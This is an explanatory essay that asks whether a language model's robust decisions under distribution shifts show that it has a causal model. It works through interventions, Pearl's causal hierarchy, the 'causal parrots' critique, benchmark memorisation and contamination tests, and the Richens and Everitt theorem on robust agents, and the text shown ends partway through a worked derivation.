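# Can robust behaviour under distribution shift show that a language model has a causal model?

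## What would it mean for a language model to have a causal model?

A causal model describes which variables in a system directly cause which others, and how probable each variable's values are given the values of its direct causes. We can use it to compute what will happen when someone changes part of the system from outside. Epidemiologists and economists use causal models to work out the effects of drugs and policies. Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have given these models an exact mathematical form.

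A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Language models often answer questions about causes correctly, but researchers disagree about whether they use anything like a causal model to do so. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent whose decisions stay good under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This theorem might offer a way to settle the disagreement, since a language model whose decisions stay good under such changes may have learned one too. Judging that idea requires defining some terms, including what it means for a language model to "have" a causal model.

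### Seeing a variable and setting it

Suppose we describe a street with two variables, whether it is raining and whether the umbrellas are open. It rains on 30 per cent of days. The umbrellas are open with probability 0.9 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry days, when people use them against the sun. A complete causal model of this street consists of those three numbers and a causal graph with a single arrow, from rain to umbrellas.

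Someone who sees open umbrellas should conclude that it is probably raining. Rainy days with open umbrellas make up 0.27 of all days and dry days with open umbrellas 0.07, so the probability of rain given open umbrellas is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. If a film crew orders everyone in the street to open an umbrella, the view is the same, but the probability of rain is back at its base rate of 0.3. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) makes the same point with the reverse example that closing umbrellas does not stop the rain. The notation do(X = x) means that X is set to x by an intervention rather than just observed to be x, so in this example P(rain | umbrellas open) is about 0.79 and P(rain | do(umbrellas open)) is 0.3.

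The general rule goes by the name of truncated factorisation. Without any intervention, the probability of a complete state of the system is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable's value given the values of its direct causes (its "parents", written pa). An intervention deletes the factors of the variables it sets and leaves the others alone:

$$P(v \mid do(x)) = \prod_{i:\,V_i \notin X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

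This holds for every state v that agrees with x, and every other state gets probability zero. In the street example, the film crew's order deletes the factor for umbrellas, leaving P(rain) = 0.3.

Observation alone could not have determined the direction of the arrow. In a rival model, umbrellas cause rain. They are open on 34 per cent of days, and it rains with probability 0.79 when they are open and about 0.05 when they are not. This model gives every combination of rain and umbrellas the same frequency as the true model, up to rounding. It goes wrong only when the film crew arrives, because it then predicts rain with probability 0.79.

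An unmeasured common cause can mislead just as badly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, and where age also affects recovery. The paper leaves the harm done by treatment 1 as a free parameter. If that harm is 0.1, the clinic's records show that no patients recover under treatment 0 and 37.5 per cent recover under treatment 1. But 40 per cent would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, and only 30 per cent would if it gave everyone treatment 1. A causal model of the clinic that leaves out age will therefore rank the worse treatment higher.

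*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) follows Pearl in sorting questions about a system into three kinds, from lowest to highest. Observational questions are about what goes with what, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. Interventional questions are about what happens if somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise in a particular case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Data alone can be enough to answer observational questions. For example, a shop can see from its receipts that people who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, an example from Pearl (2018), *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Pearl adds that a model able to answer counterfactual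 questions can also answer the other two kinds. But Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information of a lower kind almost always leaves higher questions open.

Causal models of the sort just described also can't answer every counterfactual question. Suppose half of all patients recover with a pill, and half recover without it. The pill might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The two cases can have the same graph and probabilities, and therefore the same answer to every interventional question. But a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second. Telling the cases apart requires a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its parents and of background factors outside the model. Schölkopf and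 colleagues accordingly list causal graphs as able to predict under interventions but unable to answer counterfactuals. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns a graph with probabilities, so even if it applied perfectly, it would leave many counterfactual questions open.

### Distribution shifts as interventions

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it is tested on. The film crew produces one, because rain and open umbrellas no longer go together as they did. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) treats shifts in general as interventions that reassign a variable's values with stated probabilities. For any given setting of a variable's parents, some such reassignment turns the variable's old distribution into its new one.

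But we can't always tell from the data which intervention took place. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that, after some tampering, lands heads three times in four. The tampering may have left heads alone and turned half of the tails into heads, or it may have turned every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails. The tosses have the same distribution either way. A tester knows which change took place if they made it themselves rather than finding it in the data.

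Richens and Everitt work with a narrower class, local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing the umbrellas open and flipping them (open becomes closed, closed becomes open). This restriction avoids assumptions about the causal arrows. An instruction such as "open the umbrellas if it rains" makes such an assumption, because it is coherent only if umbrellas don't cause rain. Testers can also mix interventions, applying one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. By mixing interventions that fix every variable at once, they can produce any joint distribution over the variables already in the model.

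Two kinds of shift fit this scheme badly. The first is a change in the set of variables. If the town roofs over the street, the old model has no variable for the roof, and no setting of its rain and umbrella variables can represent it. The second is a change in how cases enter the sample. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) repeats the classic example, the study of fighter jets that returned from combat. The jets that did not return are missing from the data, so the data give a misleading picture of where armour is most needed.

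Selection is different from intervention, as the street example shows. If the film crew opens all the umbrellas, it still rains on 30 per cent of days, but if a photographer keeps only the pictures with open umbrellas, it rains in 79 per cent of them. Intervening on a variable leaves its causes as they were, whereas selecting on it also changes the observed frequencies of its causes. Nanavati and colleagues prove a general version of this, that when the rule for keeping cases changes, the observed distributions of all variables upstream of the selection generically shift together. A mixture of interventions that fix every variable could reproduce the frequencies in the photographer's collection exactly, but only by setting the weather, which the photographer doesn't do.

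### Decisions and regret

In a decision task, an agent sees some variables, chooses an action, and receives a utility that depends on the action and the state of the environment. Suppose the agent sees the umbrellas from indoors and must decide whether to take a raincoat. The utility is 1 if it takes the coat on a rainy day or leaves it on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it sees and is told. The best policy is to take the coat only when the umbrellas are open. This succeeds on rainy days with open umbrellas (probability 0.27) and on dry days with closed ones (0.63), for an average utility of 0.90.

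Then the film crew comes, and somebody tells the agent. If the agent keeps to its old policy, it takes the coat every time and earns 0.30. The best policy now is to leave the coat at home, which earns 0.70. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy in the same situation, so the old policy has zero regret on ordinary days and 0.40 on film-crew days. A regret bound of 0.1 over both situations requires the agent to stay within 0.1 of the best policy in each, and the old policy does not meet this bound.

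| Situation | Old policy earns | Best policy earns | Regret of old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Film crew opens all umbrellas | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

An agent that planned with the rival model, in which umbrellas cause rain, would also take the coat on film-crew days and incur the same loss of 0.40. So an agent's choices under an intervention give evidence about the arrows in its model that its choices on ordinary days do not. This evidence is weak here, because an agent could also choose correctly by following a memorised rule ("no coat when there is a film crew") without understanding why it works. The theorem therefore requires good decisions under a very large set of interventions.

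### Three claims in one verb

"The language model has a causal model" can mean that it answers causal questions correctly. This is the weakest claim and the easiest to test, and it implies little about how the model produces its answers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could perfectly predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

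A stronger claim is that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the system's choices. Richens and Everitt mean this when they call a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, so that the same observational and interventional questions can be answered from either. Their reconstruction requires the list of variables in the environment, the utility function, and the agent's choices under each intervention. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sense for agents that pursue goals in several steps. It assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it obeys any axioms of rational choice. The claim is about information, so a giant table listing the best action under every intervention would satisfy it, because someone could recover the causal model from the table.

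The strongest claim is that the system's internal workings encode a causal model and use it. Li and colleagues set out what evidence for an internal model of the world should look like. A simple function, such as a linear one, should map the network's internal state onto the relevant facts about the world. An equally simple function of the raw input should do worse, since otherwise the mapping would not show that the network had learned anything. The facts should also not be easy to read off the output, because then the task itself would have forced the network to represent them. Finally, changing the internal state should change the output to match, because a network can contain a representation that its later computations ignore.

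The standard example of a network using such a representation is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when experimenters altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed systematically and predictably.

A representation of the board encodes its current state, but a causal model must also encode what would happen if somebody changed that state. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work. They also suspect that the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a local model, which operates on only some inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a causal model reconstructed from a network's behaviour must also exist inside the network.

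### True of what?

An agent can also have a causal model that is false. The agent that thinks umbrellas cause rain has one, and its decisions about taking a coat are consistent with it. Regret measures those decisions against the truth, because the tester calculates utilities from the actual street rather than from the agent's model of it. An agent with small but nonzero regret may have a model that is slightly wrong or that lacks some weak arrows.

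For a language model, we must also ask which system the causal model describes. Language models learn from text, which depends on who is writing, in what genre and for which readers. If the genre changes from news report to horoscope, the next sentence may well make a different claim about what causes what, even though the world has not changed. A network could in principle model these influences on text well while poorly modelling what the text describes, such as the weather.

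Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) base their scepticism on this gap in *Causal Parrots*. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by taking measurements on mountains or by reading it in an encyclopaedia. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only where its training text contained the causal fact, which would mean that the model has learned correlations among statements about causes. It would also learn the false causal claims in that text. They acknowledge that the conjecture is hard to test, and that where a fact came from does not matter for answering a given question correctly. Their objection therefore allows that a language model has a causal model in the weakest sense of "has". It applies when somebody makes up a new system, or changes an old one, so that no text already contains the answer.

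### The inference to be examined

Certifying that a language model has a causal model means establishing the claim from stated evidence and assumptions. A certificate would have to specify the environment and its variables, what "has" means, which interventions are covered, and how far the reconstructed probabilities might be from the true ones. It would also need a test that a system without the causal model would probably fail.

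In its short form the inference runs: robust under shifts, therefore in possession of causal structure. Written out, it has seven steps.

1. A tester specifies an environment, a decision task in it, and the utility of each action in each state.
2. The tester applies a number of interventions, tells the language model about each, and records its choices. Its regret stays below some amount δ every time.
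3. Its regret would also have stayed below δ under all the interventions that nobody tried but that the theorem requires.
4. The task meets the theorem's other conditions, and the language model's answers to prompts count as the policy of an agent in that task.
5. By the theorem, this policy determines an approximate causal model of the environment, with an error that shrinks to zero as δ does.
6. The language model therefore has a causal model of the environment, in the sense that somebody could reconstruct one from its choices.
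7. The language model therefore has a causal model inside it, and uses it to choose. This does not follow from step 6 without some further argument or evidence about the network's internal workings.

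## Why can a high score on familiar causal questions not show it?

As in the example of rain and umbrellas, two systems with opposite causal arrows can produce the same data, so a test that consists of such data gives the same score in both. Take a pump Y and an indicator light X beside it. Over several years an engineer notes the state of both at random moments and finds these frequencies:

| | Pump on | Pump off |
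|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Light off | 0.15 | 0.35 |

At least two kinds of wiring fit this log. In world A, X causes Y, because a sensor in front of the light starts the pump. The pump then runs with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 when the light is on and 0.15/0.50 = 0.3 when the light is off. In world B, Y causes X, because the pump powers the light. The light is then on with probability 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 when the pump is running and 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 when the pump is off.

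Someone who sees only the light and has to guess the state of the pump does best to guess that Y equals X. This rule is right 0.45 + 0.35 = 80 per cent of the time in both worlds, and no other rule that uses only the light does better. The expected score of any such rule f is

$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where f(x) is the rule's guess for x, and the last term is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The score depends only on the rule and on the joint distribution P, which is the same in A and B. So an engineer who understands world A, an engineer who lives in world A but believes in world B, and a card with "Y = X" written on it all score 80 per cent. A longer test only measures the same 80 per cent more exactly.

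Now someone disconnects the light from its usual controls and sets it by tossing a fair coin. In world A the sensor still responds to the light, so the rule is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80 per cent of the time. In world B the pump runs 60 per cent of the time however the coin lands, so the rule's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while always guessing "on" is right 60 per cent of the time.

The log also fits a world C, in which a hidden timer controls both devices and neither affects the other. Setting the light by coin toss does not distinguish C from B, but setting the pump that way does. The table shows the percentage of time the light and pump agree.

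| World | Ordinary days | Coin sets the light | Coin sets the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: light causes pump | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| B: pump causes light | 80 | 50 | 81 |
| C: hidden timer causes both | 80 | 50 | 50 |

An engineer can find out which world is real by intervening, or by already knowing something about the wiring. Richens and Everitt's proof starts from the related fact that an agent's decisions under interventions can reveal which causal arrow it relies on.

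### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the gap in the pump example occurs generally. Their result, the causal hierarchy theorem, concerns structural causal models, the richer kind that can also answer counterfactual questions.

Suppose that one of the structural causal models over a fixed set of observed variables is the true one. The interventional layer "collapses" into the observational layer if every model that agrees with the true one on all observational probabilities also agrees with it on all interventional ones. A scientist could then read off the effects of interventions from any model that fit the data, even a wrong one. The counterfactual layer could collapse into the interventional layer in the same sense. By the theorem, the set of models for which any such collapse occurs has measure zero.

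"Almost never" here means "with measure zero". If we draw a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse is 0. Models with a collapse do exist, just as a random number between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half. For example, if X is a fair coin toss and Y always copies X, the observational and interventional facts together determine every counterfactual.

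However, the exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, because every structural causal model has a rival with the same observational distribution and different effects of interventions. If the variables depend on each other, the rival can be a version of world C, with one hidden factor that drives them all. If they are independent, a rival can include a real effect that doesn't show in the observations. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of all patients take a treatment, and half of each group recover. These records would be the same whether the treatment does nothing or a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment and happen never to take it, in which case treating everyone would raise recovery from 50 to 75 per cent.

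*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar result with a different notion of size. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a set of models that is "meager", a standard topological term for negligible.

Causal inference from observations is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but it requires assumptions that come from outside the data. If the engineer may assume that the pump cannot affect the light and that nothing hidden affects both, the engineer can conclude from the log alone that switching the light on makes the pump run with probability 0.9.

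If a test's items come from the same source as the training data, the best a model can do is match the observational distribution perfectly. Even a perfect match is compatible with at least two different accounts of what interventions do, and more data or a larger network would not resolve this ambiguity.

### Causal parrots

A language model, though, is trained on text rather than a log of lights and pumps, and an examiner can ask it causal questions in words. For example, the examiner can ask how likely the pump is to run if somebody switches the light on by hand. The probability is 0.9 in world A and 0.6 in world B, so the question distinguishes the two worlds, which the log does not. Whether a correct answer is evidence of a causal model depends on how the language model got it.

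Zečević and colleagues think that language models get such answers through a "loop hole" in the theorem. Causal conclusions require causal assumptions, and they ask what happens if the observational data already contain those assumptions. To make this precise, they use what they call a meta model, a structural causal model whose variables are causal facts about another system.

They illustrate this with an old correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Suppose national wealth causes both, and each variable is either high or low. Wealth is high with probability 1/2. Chocolate consumption is high exactly when wealth is high and a fair coin lands heads, and the number of laureates is high exactly when wealth is high and a second fair coin lands heads. Countries with high chocolate consumption then have many laureates with probability 1/2, against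 1/4 for countries in general. If a government made everyone eat chocolate, the probability of many laureates would stay at 1/4.

The observed frequencies of chocolate and laureates are not enough to establish the probability of many laureates under the intervention. But suppose we can also observe a variable W whose value is the causal graph, written as a table of which variable points to which. Anyone who observes W learns that no arrow leads from chocolate to laureates, so this probability must equal the ordinary probability of many laureates, 1/4. Observing W thus answers an interventional question about chocolate and laureates without any intervention. An encyclopaedia article that explains the correlation provides the same kind of information, as would a manual for the pump that contained the sentence "the light starts the pump".

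Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models always get their correct causal answers this way. To prove it, they would have to identify the meta model behind the training text, show that the causal facts are the best answers by the measure used in training, and show that language models give those answers. They consider the first two tasks infeasible or close to it, so their experiments test only whether the models give the right answers.

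On 20 questions about chains ("If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?"), GPT-3 answered 45 per cent correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. Zečević and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of the questions. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions that used invented nouns such as "quab" and "blaong". Because the nouns were invented, GPT-4 presumably applied a general pattern about chains of causes, which ordinary text contains, to the unfamiliar names.

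The conjecture is consistent with this result if general patterns count as causal facts in the training text. But the word "parrot" fits less well as those patterns become more general. A system that learned the rule of truncated factorisation from textbooks and applied it correctly to any new graph would also be using a pattern from its training text. The disagreement is then about how widely the patterns apply, and questions whose answers are already in print can't settle that.

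### Training text reports experiments

Judea Pearl, whose hierarchy the theorem formalises, has accepted that training on text changes the argument. In 2018, he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie placed machine learning on the hierarchy's lowest rung, observation. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether ChatGPT had changed this. Pearl replied that he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information.

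Pearl tried ChatGPT on his own example of a firing squad, in which a captain signals two riflemen, both fire, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the second rifleman would still have shot. Pearl called this an A+ answer but denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected that a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculation, would require prompting from scratch.

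Pearl told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" for text. In the Peterman Post interview *Turing Award Winner*, he puts it better, saying that language models do not violate the restrictions. Answering an interventional question requires interventional information, and language models get it from articles by physicians and others who had already interpreted the data. The theorem therefore still holds, but the premise that a language model learns from observations alone is false.

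*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives a more detailed version of this reply. A physics textbook may include the result of an intervention, for example that clamping one oscillator breaks the correlation between two others. A language model that learns to continue such text picks up regularities in how scientists write about causes, and these reflect real causal structure because the writers understood it.

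The philosopher Justin Tiehen draws a different conclusion from the same premise. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, he concludes that language models should eventually pass Pearl's test, in which a machine answers causal questions about a simple story, and that this is a fault in the test. Causal relations may be unobservable, but the word "cause" is as visible in a text as the word "red", so a system that learns only conditional probabilities over text can learn which counterfactual sentences tend to follow a description of a firing squad. Such a system could pass by relying on what people who understand interventions have written about them. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen goes further and argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. That does not follow from the fault in the test, because if a system could pass without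 causal understanding, passing is only weak evidence of understanding, not evidence against it.

Experiments also suggest that learning from other people's interventions can produce more than recitation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert who worked with systems of five variables, A to E. In each episode, the expert first intervened on every variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. During training, the network only learned to predict the expert's actions and never acted itself. In all the training systems, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect.

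Lampinen and colleagues then gave the network new systems in which D was on the strongest route to E, and let it carry out its own interventions. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. So the network used a kind of causal link that was absent from its training data. In another experiment, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, generalised intervention strategies from a few worked examples with explanations.

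These results count against the strong claim that a passive learner can only repeat causal facts. However, the network had to intervene on the new system at test time, and follow-up experiments showed that observing the system was not enough. The network had learned how to find out causal structure, which is different from already having a model of that system.

Since a language model's training text includes reports of interventions, the causal hierarchy theorem alone cannot show that it lacks a causal model. But if anything, this makes a high score on familiar questions less informative, because the more causal facts the text contains, the more questions the model can answer by recall. The theorem still applies to a system that no text describes in causal terms, such as a pump known only from its log. Pearl therefore proposes raw data as the real test, in which a language model would get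 patient records and the chance to run some experiments, but no articles, and would have to work out what causes what.

### Memorised graphs

Experiments can partly show how much of the success on standard tests comes from recall. Much of the work concerns causal discovery, the task of finding the causal graph over a given list of variables. Researchers often score models' answers against graphs from BNLearn, a public repository whose best-known graphs date from the 1990s. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised these graphs.

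In one of their tests, the model received only a dataset's name and had to list its variables. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if an answer contains every correct item and nothing else. The model scored 1.00 on the graphs called Cancer, Child and Alarm, 0.75 on Asia, and 0.06 on Insurance. The high scores are strong evidence of memory, because causal reasoning can't reveal which variables are in a dataset called Alarm. In another test, the model received the variables and had to supply all the arrows. It scored 1.00 on Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, but only 0.36 to 0.49 on the larger graphs. This evidence of memory is less clear, because anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer can draw some of the arrows in a small medical graph without having seen it.

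In the same tests on four graphs that experts had published more recently, the model scored zero on every graph when given only the dataset's name. The difference also appeared in causal discovery, where a method that relies on a language model's knowledge reached an F1 of 0.93 on the Asia graph and 0.54 on a new graph of Alzheimer's disease.

The gap between 0.93 and 0.54 may not be due to memory alone, because the new graph may also be harder. Five experts drew it, they disagreed substantially, and the final version kept the arrows that at least two of them had drawn. One of the memory results is also odd, since the model scored 0.00 when it had to supply the arrows of the Alzheimer's graph from the list of variables, although the discovery method scored 0.54 on the same graph. The prompts or the scoring must account for some of that difference.

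Other researchers have looked for memorisation and found little. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many arrows a language model got wrong when given only the variable names. It made no errors on Asia and an average of 0.7 on Cancer, but 43.8 on Alarm and 118.7 on a graph called Hailfinder. With fuller descriptions, the model did about as well when their order was scrambled as when it was not. The paper takes this as evidence against memorised graphs, but grants that nobody can rule out contamination when developers keep their training data secret. The many errors on the big graphs suggest that the model could not recite them from names alone, but either memory or medical knowledge could explain its perfect score on Asia.

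*DMCD* (2026), which describes a method that combines a language model with statistical tests, used different probes for memorisation. The researchers asked the model to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind each benchmark, and to name the paper from a description of its variables. They found no evidence that memorised graphs accounted for their results, but a model can know a graph without being able to name the paper it came from. The researchers also note that deleting the variable descriptions would not separate memory from reasoning, because the names alone give strong hints about what causes what.

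*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a more general check, using a detection method published in 2025. The tester measures how confidently a model predicts a test item, then adds other examples from the same dataset to the prompt and measures again. The extra examples usually raise confidence on unseen material, but they tend to disrupt recall of memorised material and lower confidence. The dataset's contamination score is the share of items for which confidence falls. The method requires the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, which several developers of closed models do not disclose.

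### CausalProbe and the problem of staying fresh

Another approach is to ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with CausalProbe 2024, a set of questions built from articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. The training data of the four language models they tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023. GPT-3.5 turbo turned the articles into 3,461 easy and 3,461 hard multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. The hard version adds invented cause-and-effect pairs as wrong options.

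The comparison includes three older sets. COPA has everyday questions from 2011 or earlier, e-CARE draws on general statements released before 2020, and CausalNet has scenarios that ChatGPT generated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without special prompting.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
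| e-CARE | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 30 percentage points lower on the hard version of CausalProbe than on COPA. Faulty questions do not explain most of this drop. Chi and colleagues had three volunteers answer each of 260 hard questions, and kept the 232 that at least two volunteers answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus still scored 73.3 per cent on those.

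Chi and colleagues conclude that these models retrieve causal knowledge from their training and do not reason their way to new causal knowledge. The scores fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because the benchmarks differ in more than how new their material is. The hard questions contain deliberately misleading options, and the passages make CausalProbe partly a test of reading. Contrary to what the paper reports, the scores also do not fall steadily as the material gets newer. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. CausalNet may resemble their training text because ChatGPT wrote it, but the same could be true of CausalProbe, which GPT-3.5 turbo wrote.

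The paper's statistical check on freshness doesn't help either. It assumes that unseen text contains more words to which a model assigns a low probability. By that measure, the CausalProbe questions look more familiar to the two LLaMA models than COPA does, although Chi and colleagues interpret the numbers the opposite way. The case for freshness therefore rests on the dates of the articles, which rule out word-for-word copies. But Chi and colleagues concede that a model's training data may include similar events. For example, a model could use earlier reports of other floods to answer a question about how a particular flood in 2024 affected roads.

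All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) found that by the spring of 2025 ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini could correctly identify causes in "neuron diagrams", small drawings of cells that excite or inhibit each other. Philosophers use these diagrams to argue about hard cases of causation. The task is more abstract than choosing the likely effect of a news event, but the chatbots may well have read the long philosophical literature the diagrams come from, so they could again be recalling answers.

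CausalProbe's articles are now more than two and a half years old, so a language model with more recent training data may have read them, along with the published questions and commentary on both. A high score from a model that has read this material would be a high score on familiar questions. Any fixed set of questions about the real world eventually has this problem, so researchers have to keep replacing it. A tester can avoid the problem by changing the system that the questions are about, so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In the pump and light example, the tester would tell the language model that a coin flip now sets the light, and check whether the model's guesses about the pump change as the wiring requires.

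## What does the proof about robust agents establish?

Richens and Everitt reconstruct the causal model of an environment from an agent's decisions, and their method works even if neither the agent nor the observer can see the variables in question. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. Nobody can detect the diseases directly, but some treatments act on them. Under strict conditions, an observer could intervene on one disease or the other, note how the doctor's prescribing changes, and work out how common the diseases are and which one causes the other.

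### The decision task

The proof represents the task as a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with two extra nodes, one for the agent's decision and one for its utility. Arrows into the decision come from the variables the agent can see, and arrows into the utility come from the variables that affect it.

In the earlier example of the pump and the indicator light, suppose an engineer has to guess whether the pump is running, and earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. This score is the utility, and arrows run to it from the guess and from the pump, Y. If the engineer can see the light, X, another arrow runs from X to the guess. World A also has an arrow from X to Y, and world B has one from Y to X. A tester tries to work out which world is real by watching the engineer's guesses.

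The tester starts out knowing the full list of environment variables, the utility function and what the agent can see, but not the causal arrows between the variables or the probabilities. The list must include every common cause of any two variables on it.

Two assumptions restrict the task. The first is that the agent's action doesn't affect any environment variable that in turn affects the utility. Classification and prediction tasks, such as guessing whether the pump is running, usually satisfy this. Switching the pump on violates it, as do most robotics tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the result for actions that do affect the environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

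The second assumption is that at least two distributions over the environment's variables have different best policies, so no single policy is best everywhere. This rules out tasks in which one action is best in every state and tasks in which the agent sees everything that matters. For example, an engineer who can hear the pump will be right under every intervention just by reporting what they hear, whatever the wiring, so a tester could learn nothing about causes from their perfect record.

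The agent's decisions must stay good under every mixture of local interventions, such as fixing or flipping variables. The tester can also hide some of what the agent normally sees. Richens and Everitt count hiding as a local intervention, but *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed commentary on the paper, disputes this. Fixing the light at "on" would make it uninformative to the engineer, but in world A it would also change how often the pump runs. Hiding is therefore better treated as an extra power of the tester, who must control what the agent reads. The utility function stays the same throughout.

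### The three theorems

Theorem 1 shows that if an agent has zero regret, its policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility. This holds for almost all environments that meet the two assumptions. "Upstream" includes variables that affect the utility only through the agent's decision, such as a light that the engineer sees but that has no effect on the pump. The theorem doesn't cover variables that affect neither the utility nor what the agent sees.

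Theorem 2 allows the agent some regret, up to δ under every shift. Its policies then determine an approximate causal model, in which each probability P′ differs from the true one by a limited amount:

$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

The error limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstructed graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

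Theorem 3 proves the converse. Anyone who has the true causal model can compute the best policy under any of these shifts, both for the original utility function and for any other that depends on the same variables. Someone whose model is slightly wrong can compute policies with slight regret. So an approximate causal model is enough for robust decisions, and Theorem 2 shows that it is also necessary. Researchers already knew that an exact model was enough, but the proof that a causal model is necessary is new.

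As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost all" excludes only a set of environments with measure zero, though here the payoffs can vary as well as the probabilities. Suppose the engineer also gets a small bonus on rainy days, whatever the guess. Rain then affects the utility but not which guess is better, so the guesses can't reveal how often it rains. In an example from Richens and Everitt, the utility is the action plus a quantity Y, and another variable X controls only how widely Y varies. The choice of action can't reveal anything about X either.

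Payoffs drawn at random would almost never include a bonus that is exactly equal for both guesses, but people who design tasks and pay schemes often include such bonuses on purpose. The excluded environments may therefore be more common in practice than "measure zero" suggests.

### How decisions reveal an arrow

The proof relies on switch points. Suppose the engineer can't see the light and the tester fixes it on, written do(X = 1). The probability p that the pump then runs is 0.9 in world A, where the light starts the pump, and 0.6 in world B, where the light makes no difference. The engineer should guess that the pump is on in both worlds, so the guess under this intervention alone doesn't distinguish them.

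The tester therefore mixes it with a second intervention under which "off" is certain to be right, do(X = 1, Y = 0). The first happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The engineer knows q, but not which of the two has happened. The pump then runs with probability qp, so "on" earns qp on average and "off" earns 1 − qp. The best guess changes from "off" to "on" where these are equal:

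$$q = \frac{1}{2p}$$

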